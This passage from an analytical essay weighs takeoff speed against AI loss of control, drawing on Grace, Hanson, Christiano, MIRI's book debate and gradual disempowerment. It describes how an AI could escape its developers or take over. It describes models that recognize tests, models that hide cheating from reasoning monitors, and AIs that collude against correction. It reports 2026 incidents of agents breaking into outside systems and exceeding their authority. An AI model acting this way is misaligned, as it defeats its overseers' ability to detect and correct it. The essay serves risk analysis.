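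AI researchers seem to take a similar view on average. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. The median estimates for explosive technological progress worldwide over the same periods were 20 percent and 80 percent. Most respondents therefore did not expect a sudden explosion, but they did not rule one out, and they thought very large changes were likely within thirty years of human-level AI.

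### Fast progress that never explodes

Growth curves with the same shape can rise at very different speeds. Thorstad notes that if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every month, it would take ten months. Both curves are exponential, and neither becomes infinite in finite time.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even if the growth rate of AI capabilities rose at first, it would probably stop rising once developers could no longer shorten the time between AI generations. If each generation were twice as capable as the last and the shortest possible interval were two months, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential, but AI would still become 64 times as capable every year.

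Progress can also be very fast for a while even as it slows down. In another hypothetical case, a company's software efficiency has been tripling every year, or doubling about every seven and a half months. AI then takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the next doubling takes a tenth as long. The table shows how much software progress follows, measured in years of progress at the old pace. In every row, the returns parameter r is 1 or less, so progress never accelerates after the initial jump.

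| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.6 years of progress | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 6.7 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 | 20 | 50 |

At r = 0.7, the company makes four years' worth of progress in the first year but only about three more years' worth over the next four. That first year could still be dangerous, particularly if AI started it close to an important capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. At r = 0.5, the company has fallen behind its old pace by the fifth year, although the old pace also depended on a growing supply of chips.

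Technology as a whole could also change very rapidly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of a more than 50 percent chance that AI will lead to at least a century of technological progress in a decade. Progress would need to be ten times faster on average, and that speed-up could stay constant throughout the decade.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim is therefore plausible for the effects of speed that depend on how much changes within a few months or years. Lawmakers and engineers would have too little time to respond if AI systems became dangerous within a year, whether or not growth then levelled off.

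The claim could fail in at least two ways. First, the rapid period may end too early. Four years of progress in one year may not take AI past any dangerous threshold, and people would have more time after that. The strong version avoids this problem because growth continues until AI is far beyond human ability. Second, the weak version provides much less support for a single dominant system. If the leader starts the year three months ahead in the r = 0.7 row, its head start is worth more than usual, but its rivals can catch up as its progress slows. "Nearly as worrying" is therefore more plausible as a claim about having too little time than as a claim about one project taking over the world.

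### How much power is enough

The danger from a short burst of progress, or from a long, slow climb, depends on how capable AI systems have to be before people can no longer correct them. Escaping correction takes less capability than dominating the world. A system that had copied itself to computers its developers could not find would be out of their control, even if it were much weaker than any government. That loss of control might not be permanent, because people could track down the copies or defend themselves against them.

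Grace thinks people usually underestimate how capable an AI would have to be to overpower humanity. Like Hanson, she attributes human power mostly to sharing rather than individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not radically shorten it. Grace says that anyone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

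This is a good argument against the lone genius in a basement, but it is weaker against AI systems that start with most of what people have written down. Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. There could also be many of them. If a company ran a million copies of an AI about as able as a good engineer, each working around the clock at ten times human speed, together they would do as much thinking as 42 million people working forty hours a week. If the copies secretly spent 1 percent of their effort on their own plans, that would match the work of 420,000 full-time people, about four times the staff of the Manhattan Project.

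Most of the people on the Manhattan Project, however, built and ran factories, and enriching uranium takes physical work as well as thought. The AI copies would also need to share an aim and hide what they were doing. Having many copies can make up for a lack of genius much more easily in hacking, fraud or persuasion than in making weapons.

Grace says that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own goals, and how much of that goes into gaining power. She thinks AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. These amounts are so far apart that almost any forecast falls between them, but they show why a slow takeoff would not rule out a takeover, since the total could grow for decades through ordinary sales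 of chips and software.

Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world, and elephants do not rule gnats, though they are smarter. One could object that all humans are nearly equal in ability compared with what an AI might reach. Grace responds that in chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 rating points, roughly comparable to the gap between amateurs and a player who moves at random. If other skills vary as widely, the most able people are far ahead of the rest and still do not dominate them.

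But salaries show what employers will pay one person for one job. They are weak evidence of what a large group of very able people could do against everyone else if it acted as one. Chess suggests that a large enough advantage in skill is nearly always decisive when both sides start with the same pieces. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks can lose to an ordinary club player, so the outcome with AI systems also depends on the resources people let them have.

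Grace expects AI systems to start with very few resources or rights. They might have no property, no vote and no wages, and their owners would collect the income from their work. People would have good reason to distrust them and to give important jobs to humans who use AI only as a tool. She thinks a person using AI this way could do nearly as well as an independent AI on large, unhurried tasks, just as the few seconds it takes to get out a calculator hardly matter when making a big financial decision.

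These protections could hold AI systems back for a long time, but owners and governments can give them away. Bales and colleagues mention militaries that might let AI control their drones. An owner who has an AI run a company still collects the profits, but may gradually lose the knowledge to run it without the AI. Distrust protects people only if they can tell which systems deserve it, and an AI might appear safe during development and become dangerous once in use. Grace also concedes that an independent AI would have a substantial advantage over a person with tools in situations that change quickly. A conflict over control is likely to be such a situation, because an attack on a computer network may succeed or fail within minutes.

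Grace's best challenge is to replace "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, gain from more power, and can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Yet hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity. She says that if this is because corporations consist of people, or are not clever or single-minded enough, the argument about AI has to mention these features.

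A corporation that wanted to do something terrible would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a newspaper. It also can't copy its best manager overnight or act faster than its staff can read their messages. AI systems might have none of these limits, even if each were only about as intelligent as a capable employee. They would still need people for most physical work until robots could do it, which is a better reason to doubt the restated argument than the absence of an intelligence explosion. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

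## Warnings, repeated attempts and time to respond

Many people who expect a slow takeoff also expect to get through it safely, because they think AI systems would fail in small ways before any could fail catastrophically. Hanson gave this as a reason to wait, and Carlsmith allows for it in his estimates.

1. If progress is slow, people will build and use many weaker AI systems before anyone builds one that could take over.
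2. When the weaker systems fail, the damage is survivable.
3. People notice the failures and find out how to prevent them.
4. The fixes still work on systems that could take over.

Slow progress by itself means only that weaker systems will come first. Their failures should nearly always be survivable, although an AI too weak to take over could still help somebody start an epidemic. Companies and governments will determine whether people learn from these failures, and the fixes may stop working, depending on how AI systems change as they become more capable.

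### The case for learning along the way

The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the classic arguments for AI risk in a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He thought they described developers making an AI very capable first and finding out about its goals afterwards. In practice developers have to work on both together. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that throws away everything on the floor, so it has to teach the robot what people want before anyone would call it good at cleaning. Garfinkel also expected that, with gradual progress, small accidents would draw attention to a problem before large ones could happen. This works well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but less well for an AI that does its job properly only because doing so is currently the best way to achieve some other goal.

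Christiano's optimism rests on what developers can do during training. Yudkowsky and his colleagues often point out that natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and yet people invented contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers can deliberately select for the traits they want. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have these traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully at every stage, it might keep working until the people being bred were far more capable than humans are today. His conclusion is tentative, and it depends on the breeders being able to tell who is friendly.

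The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for ordinary safeguards. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which people and organizations mostly keep control, and more and more of people's work consists of controlling AI. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own speed. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators set the pace. In slides for a talk, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades" and that there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track". Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median forecast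 and admit that it could be wrong.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects most of this. It denies both that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed and that controlling an AI without aligning it would be enough. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This is logically correct, because both sides would expect a gradual start.

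Slow adoption also protects less against loss of control than against most other dangers. A hospital may take twenty years to trust an AI with its patients, but AI companies are the first users of their own systems and adopt them quickly. Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code. An AI capable of escaping its developers would first exist on the developers' own computers, before any hospital had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that such an AI would have less to seize, because few hospitals, power stations or armies would already be run by AI. That is a real advantage, but it lasts only while adoption stays slow.

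### One try, however slow the approach

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that the four-step inference fails at its last step. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. One of their main reasons is that people can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over. Once it is strong enough, a mistake in its goals can't be corrected, so the methods have to work the first time they are used on an AI that strong.

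In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses an analogy to argue that a gradual approach doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a ruler says his general could never stage a coup because the army grows by only one soldier a day. The army will still eventually be large enough. Until then, the ruler can only see how the general behaves when a coup would fail, and a general waiting for his chance would behave the same way as a loyal one. Even if the ruler could read minds, caught the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and found a way to stop these thoughts, he wouldn't know whether the fix would last once a coup could succeed.

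In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people would have only one chance to deflect it. Their decades of experience building spacecraft would be useful, but they still couldn't try again. He argues that superintelligence also allows only one chance because failure would be global and irreversible, whether or not the problem resembles earlier ones.

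The argument that there is a first critical try is sound and doesn't depend on takeoff speed, but it doesn't establish how likely that try is to succeed. The crew of Apollo 11 also had to get their landing right the first time, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same kind of craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. That rehearsal made success much more likely. Christiano makes a similar point against Yudkowsky. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argues that people can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures.

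The value of practicing on weaker AI systems depends largely on whether a capable AI is more like the lunar lander or Bensinger's general. The lander was well suited to rehearsals because it would fly the same way whether or not the landing was real, while the general has a reason to act differently when the situation is real.

Collier, a critic of the book, doubts that the line between weak and strong systems is so sharp. In her comments on Harms's post, she says there is no particular level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, because that also depends on who is resisting it. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI systems outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity by themselves. Biologists have told her, for instance, that the bioengineering in MIRI's stories would need many slow rounds of real experiments. If she is right, people would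 have longer to practise, and on more capable systems, but they would also find it harder to tell when the practice had ended.

Later systems would also be critical tries. Suppose the first system capable of taking over is safe, and companies then build twenty more, each with an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent, unless the safe ones help people stop it.

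### The dispute over the book

The book set off an argument about whether its conclusion implicitly depends on a sudden jump in ability. In *More Was Possible* (September 2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier wrote that if progress is slow and continuous, "or even relatively fast and continuous", people will have more than one shot. She thought the book's claim that there is only one shot required assuming that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone anything. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but she didn't believe him.

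The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint on the social network X, in passages that Bensinger quotes. MacAskill said the book skips "the crucial period" between roughly human ability and strong superintelligence, when people would learn what the first superintelligent systems would be like and could use large amounts of AI labour to align them.

MIRI's side answered that the book was written to avoid this dependence. Its middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control of the world. Harms says the authors chose this plot to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed, and compared Collier's criticism to arguing with a phantom.

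Collier then withdrew her claim that everything in the book rests on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the story, engineers let Sable think for sixteen hours overnight with a new technique, and by morning it has formed a plan to escape. One commenter replied that this was only a difference of degree, because earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts without being clever enough to act on them. The commenter added that the technical advances in the story are about as large as those between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to Bensinger, the overnight run is based on the behaviour of a real OpenAI model, o3, which had done surprisingly well on a test of abstract reasoning.

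Collier's best point in response was to ask why, if Sable is just a stronger version of existing models, the lessons of their failures wouldn't help to contain it. MIRI can't answer that Sable is completely different without conceding that the story has a jump in it. Harms had already given the other possible answer, that today's work is relevant but insufficient. Bensinger compares a slower takeoff to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, and to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

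This argument means the book doesn't need a jump, but it relies on a claim about how hard alignment is. Ten years didn't help alchemists because none of their methods could have worked. If good researchers could solve alignment in fifteen years, whether takeoff takes two years or twenty could decide whether people survive. Bensinger thinks the field is nowhere near that stage, and that its methods are mostly shallow patches for misbehaviour that nobody can explain. Many researchers would accept some of this description but not that the problem is out of reach.

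MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do, including work with the help of AI, would fall short. A reader replied by asking how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. Both questions are fair, but doubt that the work will be enough justifies calling the risk unacceptable, while it doesn't justify the book's claim that everyone will almost certainly die. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of death. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he is sympathetic to the thesis when it is limited to techniques like today's, but finds the argument for extending it beyond them dubious.

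The optimists in this dispute don't expect a slow takeoff either. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger explosion. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition. Gradualists also can't be sure that takeoff will be gradual. Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise his estimate for a hard takeoff to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and according to Bensinger, he lost.

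### Whether the fixes keep working

MacAskill proposes aligning AI in small steps. People would first try to align or control an AI slightly less capable than they are. With its help, they would align one at the human level, then all of them would align a slightly more capable one, and so on. No one would have to understand a far more capable mind without help. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who also hopes that agents that are not yet strongly superhuman could help with alignment research. Mowshowitz expects this period to last years, not decades, but adds that even a few months can be enough to do a lot if people use them well.

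Bensinger expects basically no progress from this plan if companies race ahead. He predicts that the AI assistants will admit they are stumped, visibly fail to make progress, confidently lead people in the wrong direction, or work against them. He thinks an AI clever enough to solve the problem would probably also be clever enough to notice that its goals conflict with human ones. But a system could be excellent at designing and running experiments on other models long before it formed any settled view about its own interests.

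There is already some evidence that AI can do more than admit it cannot solve a problem. In Anthropic's trial on weak supervision, Claude agents did far better than the human researchers, which is the kind of help MacAskill has in mind. But their solution ran into trouble when it was moved to full-sized models, even though nobody had attempted any deception. A process made up of many small steps would have to overcome this difficulty at each one.

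A more serious difficulty is that models can recognize tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how models will behave in real use, though it doesn't mean that they behave well only when they think somebody is watching. Harms suggests that the first AI strong enough to take over might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, because scheming isn't worth the trouble for weaker systems. He isn't sure, and says he has heard people argue it both ways.

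Developers can still learn something from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but a fix can make this evidence unreliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it, so anyone who judged the fix by reading the reasoning would have concluded that it worked. In the story of Sable, the AI reasons in strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Some commenters on Harms's post expect real developers to adopt this method because it is more efficient.

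A hypothetical example shows how much these problems can reduce the value of extra time. Suppose a line of AI models has a serious flaw, and each round of checks has an independent 70 percent chance of finding it. If a fast takeoff leaves time for only one round, the checks miss the flaw 30 percent of the time. If a slow takeoff allows five rounds, they miss it about once in 400 cases. Now suppose that one flaw in ten makes the model behave well whenever it recognizes a check, so no round finds it. The checks then miss 37 percent of flaws after one round and about 10 percent after five rounds or even fifty. In this example, extra time helps a lot at first, but after a few rounds only a different kind of check would help, such as one that looks inside the model.

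### The warnings of 2026

In 2025, Harms wrote that developers were already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most companies change course. Some of the warning signs that followed in 2026 were blatant. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR concluded in an investigation published in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, with some of the break-ins happening as early as April. AI research was speeding up at the time, but nothing like an intelligence explosion had occurred.

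These incidents fit the first half of the optimists' reasoning well. The systems were far too weak to take over anything, and the damage was survivable. People noticed, though not always the people in charge. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Outside investigators then published detailed accounts within about six weeks, which gave other companies a chance to learn from the failure.

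The companies also paused or delayed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted some outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The next day President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic,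 Google and OpenAI, signed an accord calling for internal controls and outside auditors.

An optimist can read these events as evidence that the system works. Within three months of a frightening but limited failure, competing companies had interrupted valuable work, given up a product launch and agreed to let outsiders examine them. None of this would have happened if a superintelligence had appeared overnight. Mowshowitz's 2025 complaint that people were getting plenty of clear warnings and ignoring them was no longer quite true by October 2026.

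A pessimist can point out that the responses were brief and that the companies could end them whenever they chose. Less than a week after OpenAI resumed its largest run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, although the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. The accord has no legal force. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In Europe, a change to the AI law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The change took effect two weeks after the Hugging Face attack but had been under way since before the summer.

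Whether the fixes worked probably matters more than how long the pauses lasted, and the evidence on that favors the pessimist. The September escape came after OpenAI had strengthened its precautions, and the shelved model had the same general fault of exceeding its authority. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The released product has those filters, so the figures don't show how often it would do this in use, but they suggest that the underlying tendency grew between the two models while OpenAI was trying to control it.

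OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. This supports the optimists, because a company can hold a model back while it looks for a fix. But the model had shown the fault in tests, and the agents in July had also revealed theirs, by leaving a trail on other people's computers. OpenAI would have had no reason to hold back a model that concealed the same fault. Even a company that finds such a fault has to choose to wait. Anthropic's promise to take stronger precautions at its warning threshold is voluntary, like the pledge it dropped in February.

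## Losing control with no single dominant system

Growth spread across an economy, as Hanson expected, might protect people from AI systems, just as a company that breaks its safety promises can do less damage if its rivals are about as strong. An AI that turned against people would face other AIs, as well as courts, police and armies that it could not defeat alone. This would make it much harder for any one system to rule the world, but people could still lose control to many systems, even if none of them ruled the others.

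### Rival AIs and shared laws

Rival AIs might cancel out one another's advantages. Grace imagines highly skilled AI prosecutors facing equally skilled AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now. Similarly, if one company's AI attacked a bank, the bank could defend itself with another company's AI. This works only if defending is not much harder than attacking, which may not be true of engineered diseases.

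Incentives can also restrain an AI with bad aims. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly avoid very objectionable acts, because such acts aren't in their interest. She expects incentives to restrain more capable systems too, but for a smaller range of aims.

Hanson relies mainly on law to protect people. He compares choosing future AIs to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer the locals and don't need to share their values, but they care a lot about whether the locals respect property. Hanson thinks that if very capable AIs applied the same laws to people as to each other, people could live comfortably on their savings, even in a world that had become strange to them. He therefore considers good law more important than giving AIs the right values.

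The AIs might not use the same law, however. AIs that trade need rules against stealing from one another, but those rules needn't cover people. European settlers in the Americas enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) adds that people value law partly because they can process only so much information, tend towards favouritism and find it hard to coordinate. AIs without these limits would have less reason to value it. Hanson could answer that any AI might one day be the weaker party and so has a reason to protect weaker parties now. That would help people only if the AIs could not easily make rules that protected weaker AIs but excluded humans.

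Some legal scholars have recently proposed building obedience to the law into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* defends designing AI agents to obey human laws, and Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first approach" to alignment. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law that already governs people who act on behalf of others. Written law is a more definite target than human values, and courts already interpret it. But training an AI to obey the law reliably is itself an alignment problem. Hanson's version avoids that problem as long as someone strong enough and loyal to people enforces the law.

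### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control after handing most work to many AI systems. It first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that people actually have. A police department can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and investors can check their wealth on paper more easily than their real control over resources. Trial and error works well for measurable goals, and AI can try far more strategies than people can.

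At first, a police AI that has to reduce reported crime might do so by preventing crime. Later it might find that discouraging complaints works too. People would notice and choose a better measure. But as the AI systems became more complicated, people would need other AIs to find and fix such problems, and would have to judge those AIs by something measurable as well. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would resist attempts at reform. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that companies may automate even the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

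People might be getting richer the whole time, and might never agree on when things had gone wrong. This makes the story plausible. But Clarke (2020) points out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that the story does not involve extinction, so it describes an existential catastrophe only if the bad situation becomes permanent, and that Christiano doesn't make clear how likely that is. Christiano partly answers this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He says that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", the employees together are much more powerful than people and could stop them from undoing the change.

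The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training favours systems that score well, and an AI that seeks influence will score well because good work earns it a larger role. If developers give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but finds it very plausible that training would produce some by default.

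Influence-seeking AI systems would behave well while society could still recover from their failure. Later, people might depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure" and expects it to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would cause others to fail, and the influence-seekers would no longer gain anything by cooperating. If people had been good at stopping small failures early, they might have had no medium-sized ones to warn them.

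Christiano thinks all these problems are worse when progress is fast, but says he is scared even if people have several years. With a fast enough takeoff, he expects much the same failures to happen inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied this kind of problem at length. Anyone who pays an agent to do a job risks losing something when the agent knows or does things the employer can't see. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI doubled what people got done, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still be better off. He says the research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things equal, and asks whether a twelve-year-old king would really be worse off with cleverer people running his kingdom. Economists' models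 usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses.

Edward V became king of England at twelve in 1483, and within three months the uncle who was supposed to protect him had taken his throne. One case proves little, and a fair test would compare how often child rulers and adult rulers lost power to their advisers. But Edward's fate shows what the economic models usually leave out. They assume that somebody enforces the contract, while Christiano worries about agents strong enough to end it. Hanson himself says that hidden actions and easy coordination among agents make the problem harder, and AI could bring both.

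### Institutions that no longer need people

The AI systems in Christiano's scenario pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

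If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Because governments collect their taxes from AI profits, they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. With automated police and weapons, fewer people can stop an abuse of power by refusing to take part. Companies that profit from automation also spend some of that money to shape laws and public opinion, which speeds up these changes. Eventually people can no longer reverse them, even though no AI planned them.

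Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not be able to correct unhealthy ones. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they say people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment, the milder kind, might look like success. Suppose AI systems effectively control 1 percent of the world's wealth and increase it by 30 percent a year, while the wealth that people control grows by 5 percent a year. After about 22 years, people are nearly three times as rich but control only half of the world's wealth. Rising wages could be just as misleading. In a simple model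 that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

Other researchers have described similar processes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as something that many agents cause together, with no single defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after companies deploy AI. A laboratory can test whether its model is safe, but it can't test for effects that build up across society over decades, such as governments no longer depending on voters.

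### AIs that cooperate or compete at people's expense

A third route to losing control does require AIs that want power. A hundred AIs, owned by different companies, might all have aims that people would correct if they knew about them. None could resist correction alone, but all of them together might. They could cooperate even if they had nothing else in common, because each would gain from an agreement to stop people from correcting any of them.

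Such a plot would be hard to arrange. The AIs would have to find one another without attracting attention, and any of them might do better by reporting the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the plot, a group of twenty would keep it secret 36 percent of the time and a group of fifty only 8 percent. Having many different AIs therefore makes a plot more likely to be exposed, and their owners could raise the odds further by rewarding those that report one. But if the fifty were copies of one model and all made the same decision, the plot would stay secret 95 percent of the time.

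AIs might also avoid the coordination costs that hold back large human organizations. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggests that they could do this by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another. Countries that allowed this would have an economic advantage, and one AI might end up running a country's whole economy. A single dominant system would then emerge even though growth began among many competitors. Christiano says this could make his scenario worse, but he does not rely on it.

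There is little evidence yet about cooperation of this kind. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AIs can join one another in doing something forbidden. But those agents all belonged to OpenAI, so we can't infer much from the incident about whether competing companies' AIs would conspire against people.

AIs that can't trust one another could be dangerous too. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that is too small to dominate the world but large enough to threaten a catastrophe, defined as ten million or more deaths. An AI might have such a lead if it were very good at just one of hacking, persuasion or biological warfare.

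Competition could also push such an AI to act before it is ready. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of seizing power now and would have a 40 percent chance in a year, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will act first and ruin its plans. Waiting reduces its overall chance to 8 percent, so it acts now. Sotala calls one version of this "the wars of the desperate AIs". In this scenario, most attempts fail, but some do catastrophic damage first. Failed attempts could serve as clear warnings, but Sotala worries that each disaster would also weaken the institutions that have to deal with the next one.

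An AI can gain control without a fight if people hand it over. Sotala (2016) argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that people have more reason to do this as AIs make up more of the economy. In the later post, he describes an AI that officially only advises a company. If its advice has never been wrong, managers may not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

### One flaw in twenty banks

How far these dangers spread depends partly on how different the AIs are from one another. In a hypothetical country, twenty banks each use an AI to manage payments. Every AI model has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it fail in a financial panic. The country can cope with at most five banks failing at once.

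| How the banks get their AI | Chance that six or more fail in a panic |
|---|---|
| Twenty models, built independently | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Four models, each used by five banks | about 1 in 70 |
| One model, used by all twenty | 1 in 20 |

Every row has twenty banks with twenty owners and an average of one failure. But a disaster is about 150 times as likely with one model as with twenty.

Models from different developers may not be fully independent either. Developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Suppose one percentage point of each model's 5 percent risk comes from a single flaw in a method that all developers use. The chance of disaster in the top row then rises to about 1 percent, roughly thirty times what it was.

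Shared flaws also weaken the checks inside each bank, because a second copy of a model has the same blind spots as the first. An auditor built differently is better, provided it can see the payments themselves. If it sees only the payment AI's reports, it depends on the system it is supposed to check. It also needs to report to someone who can stop the payments.

Having many owners still helps with some dangers. A dishonest executive who misuses the AI at one bank doesn't control it at the others. If the flaw appears at one bank first, the rest can stop using the model, as long as they still have staff who know how to do the work without it. They get no warning if one event triggers the flaw at every bank at once, which is why a crisis is so dangerous in Christiano's account.

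### Time, property and precedent

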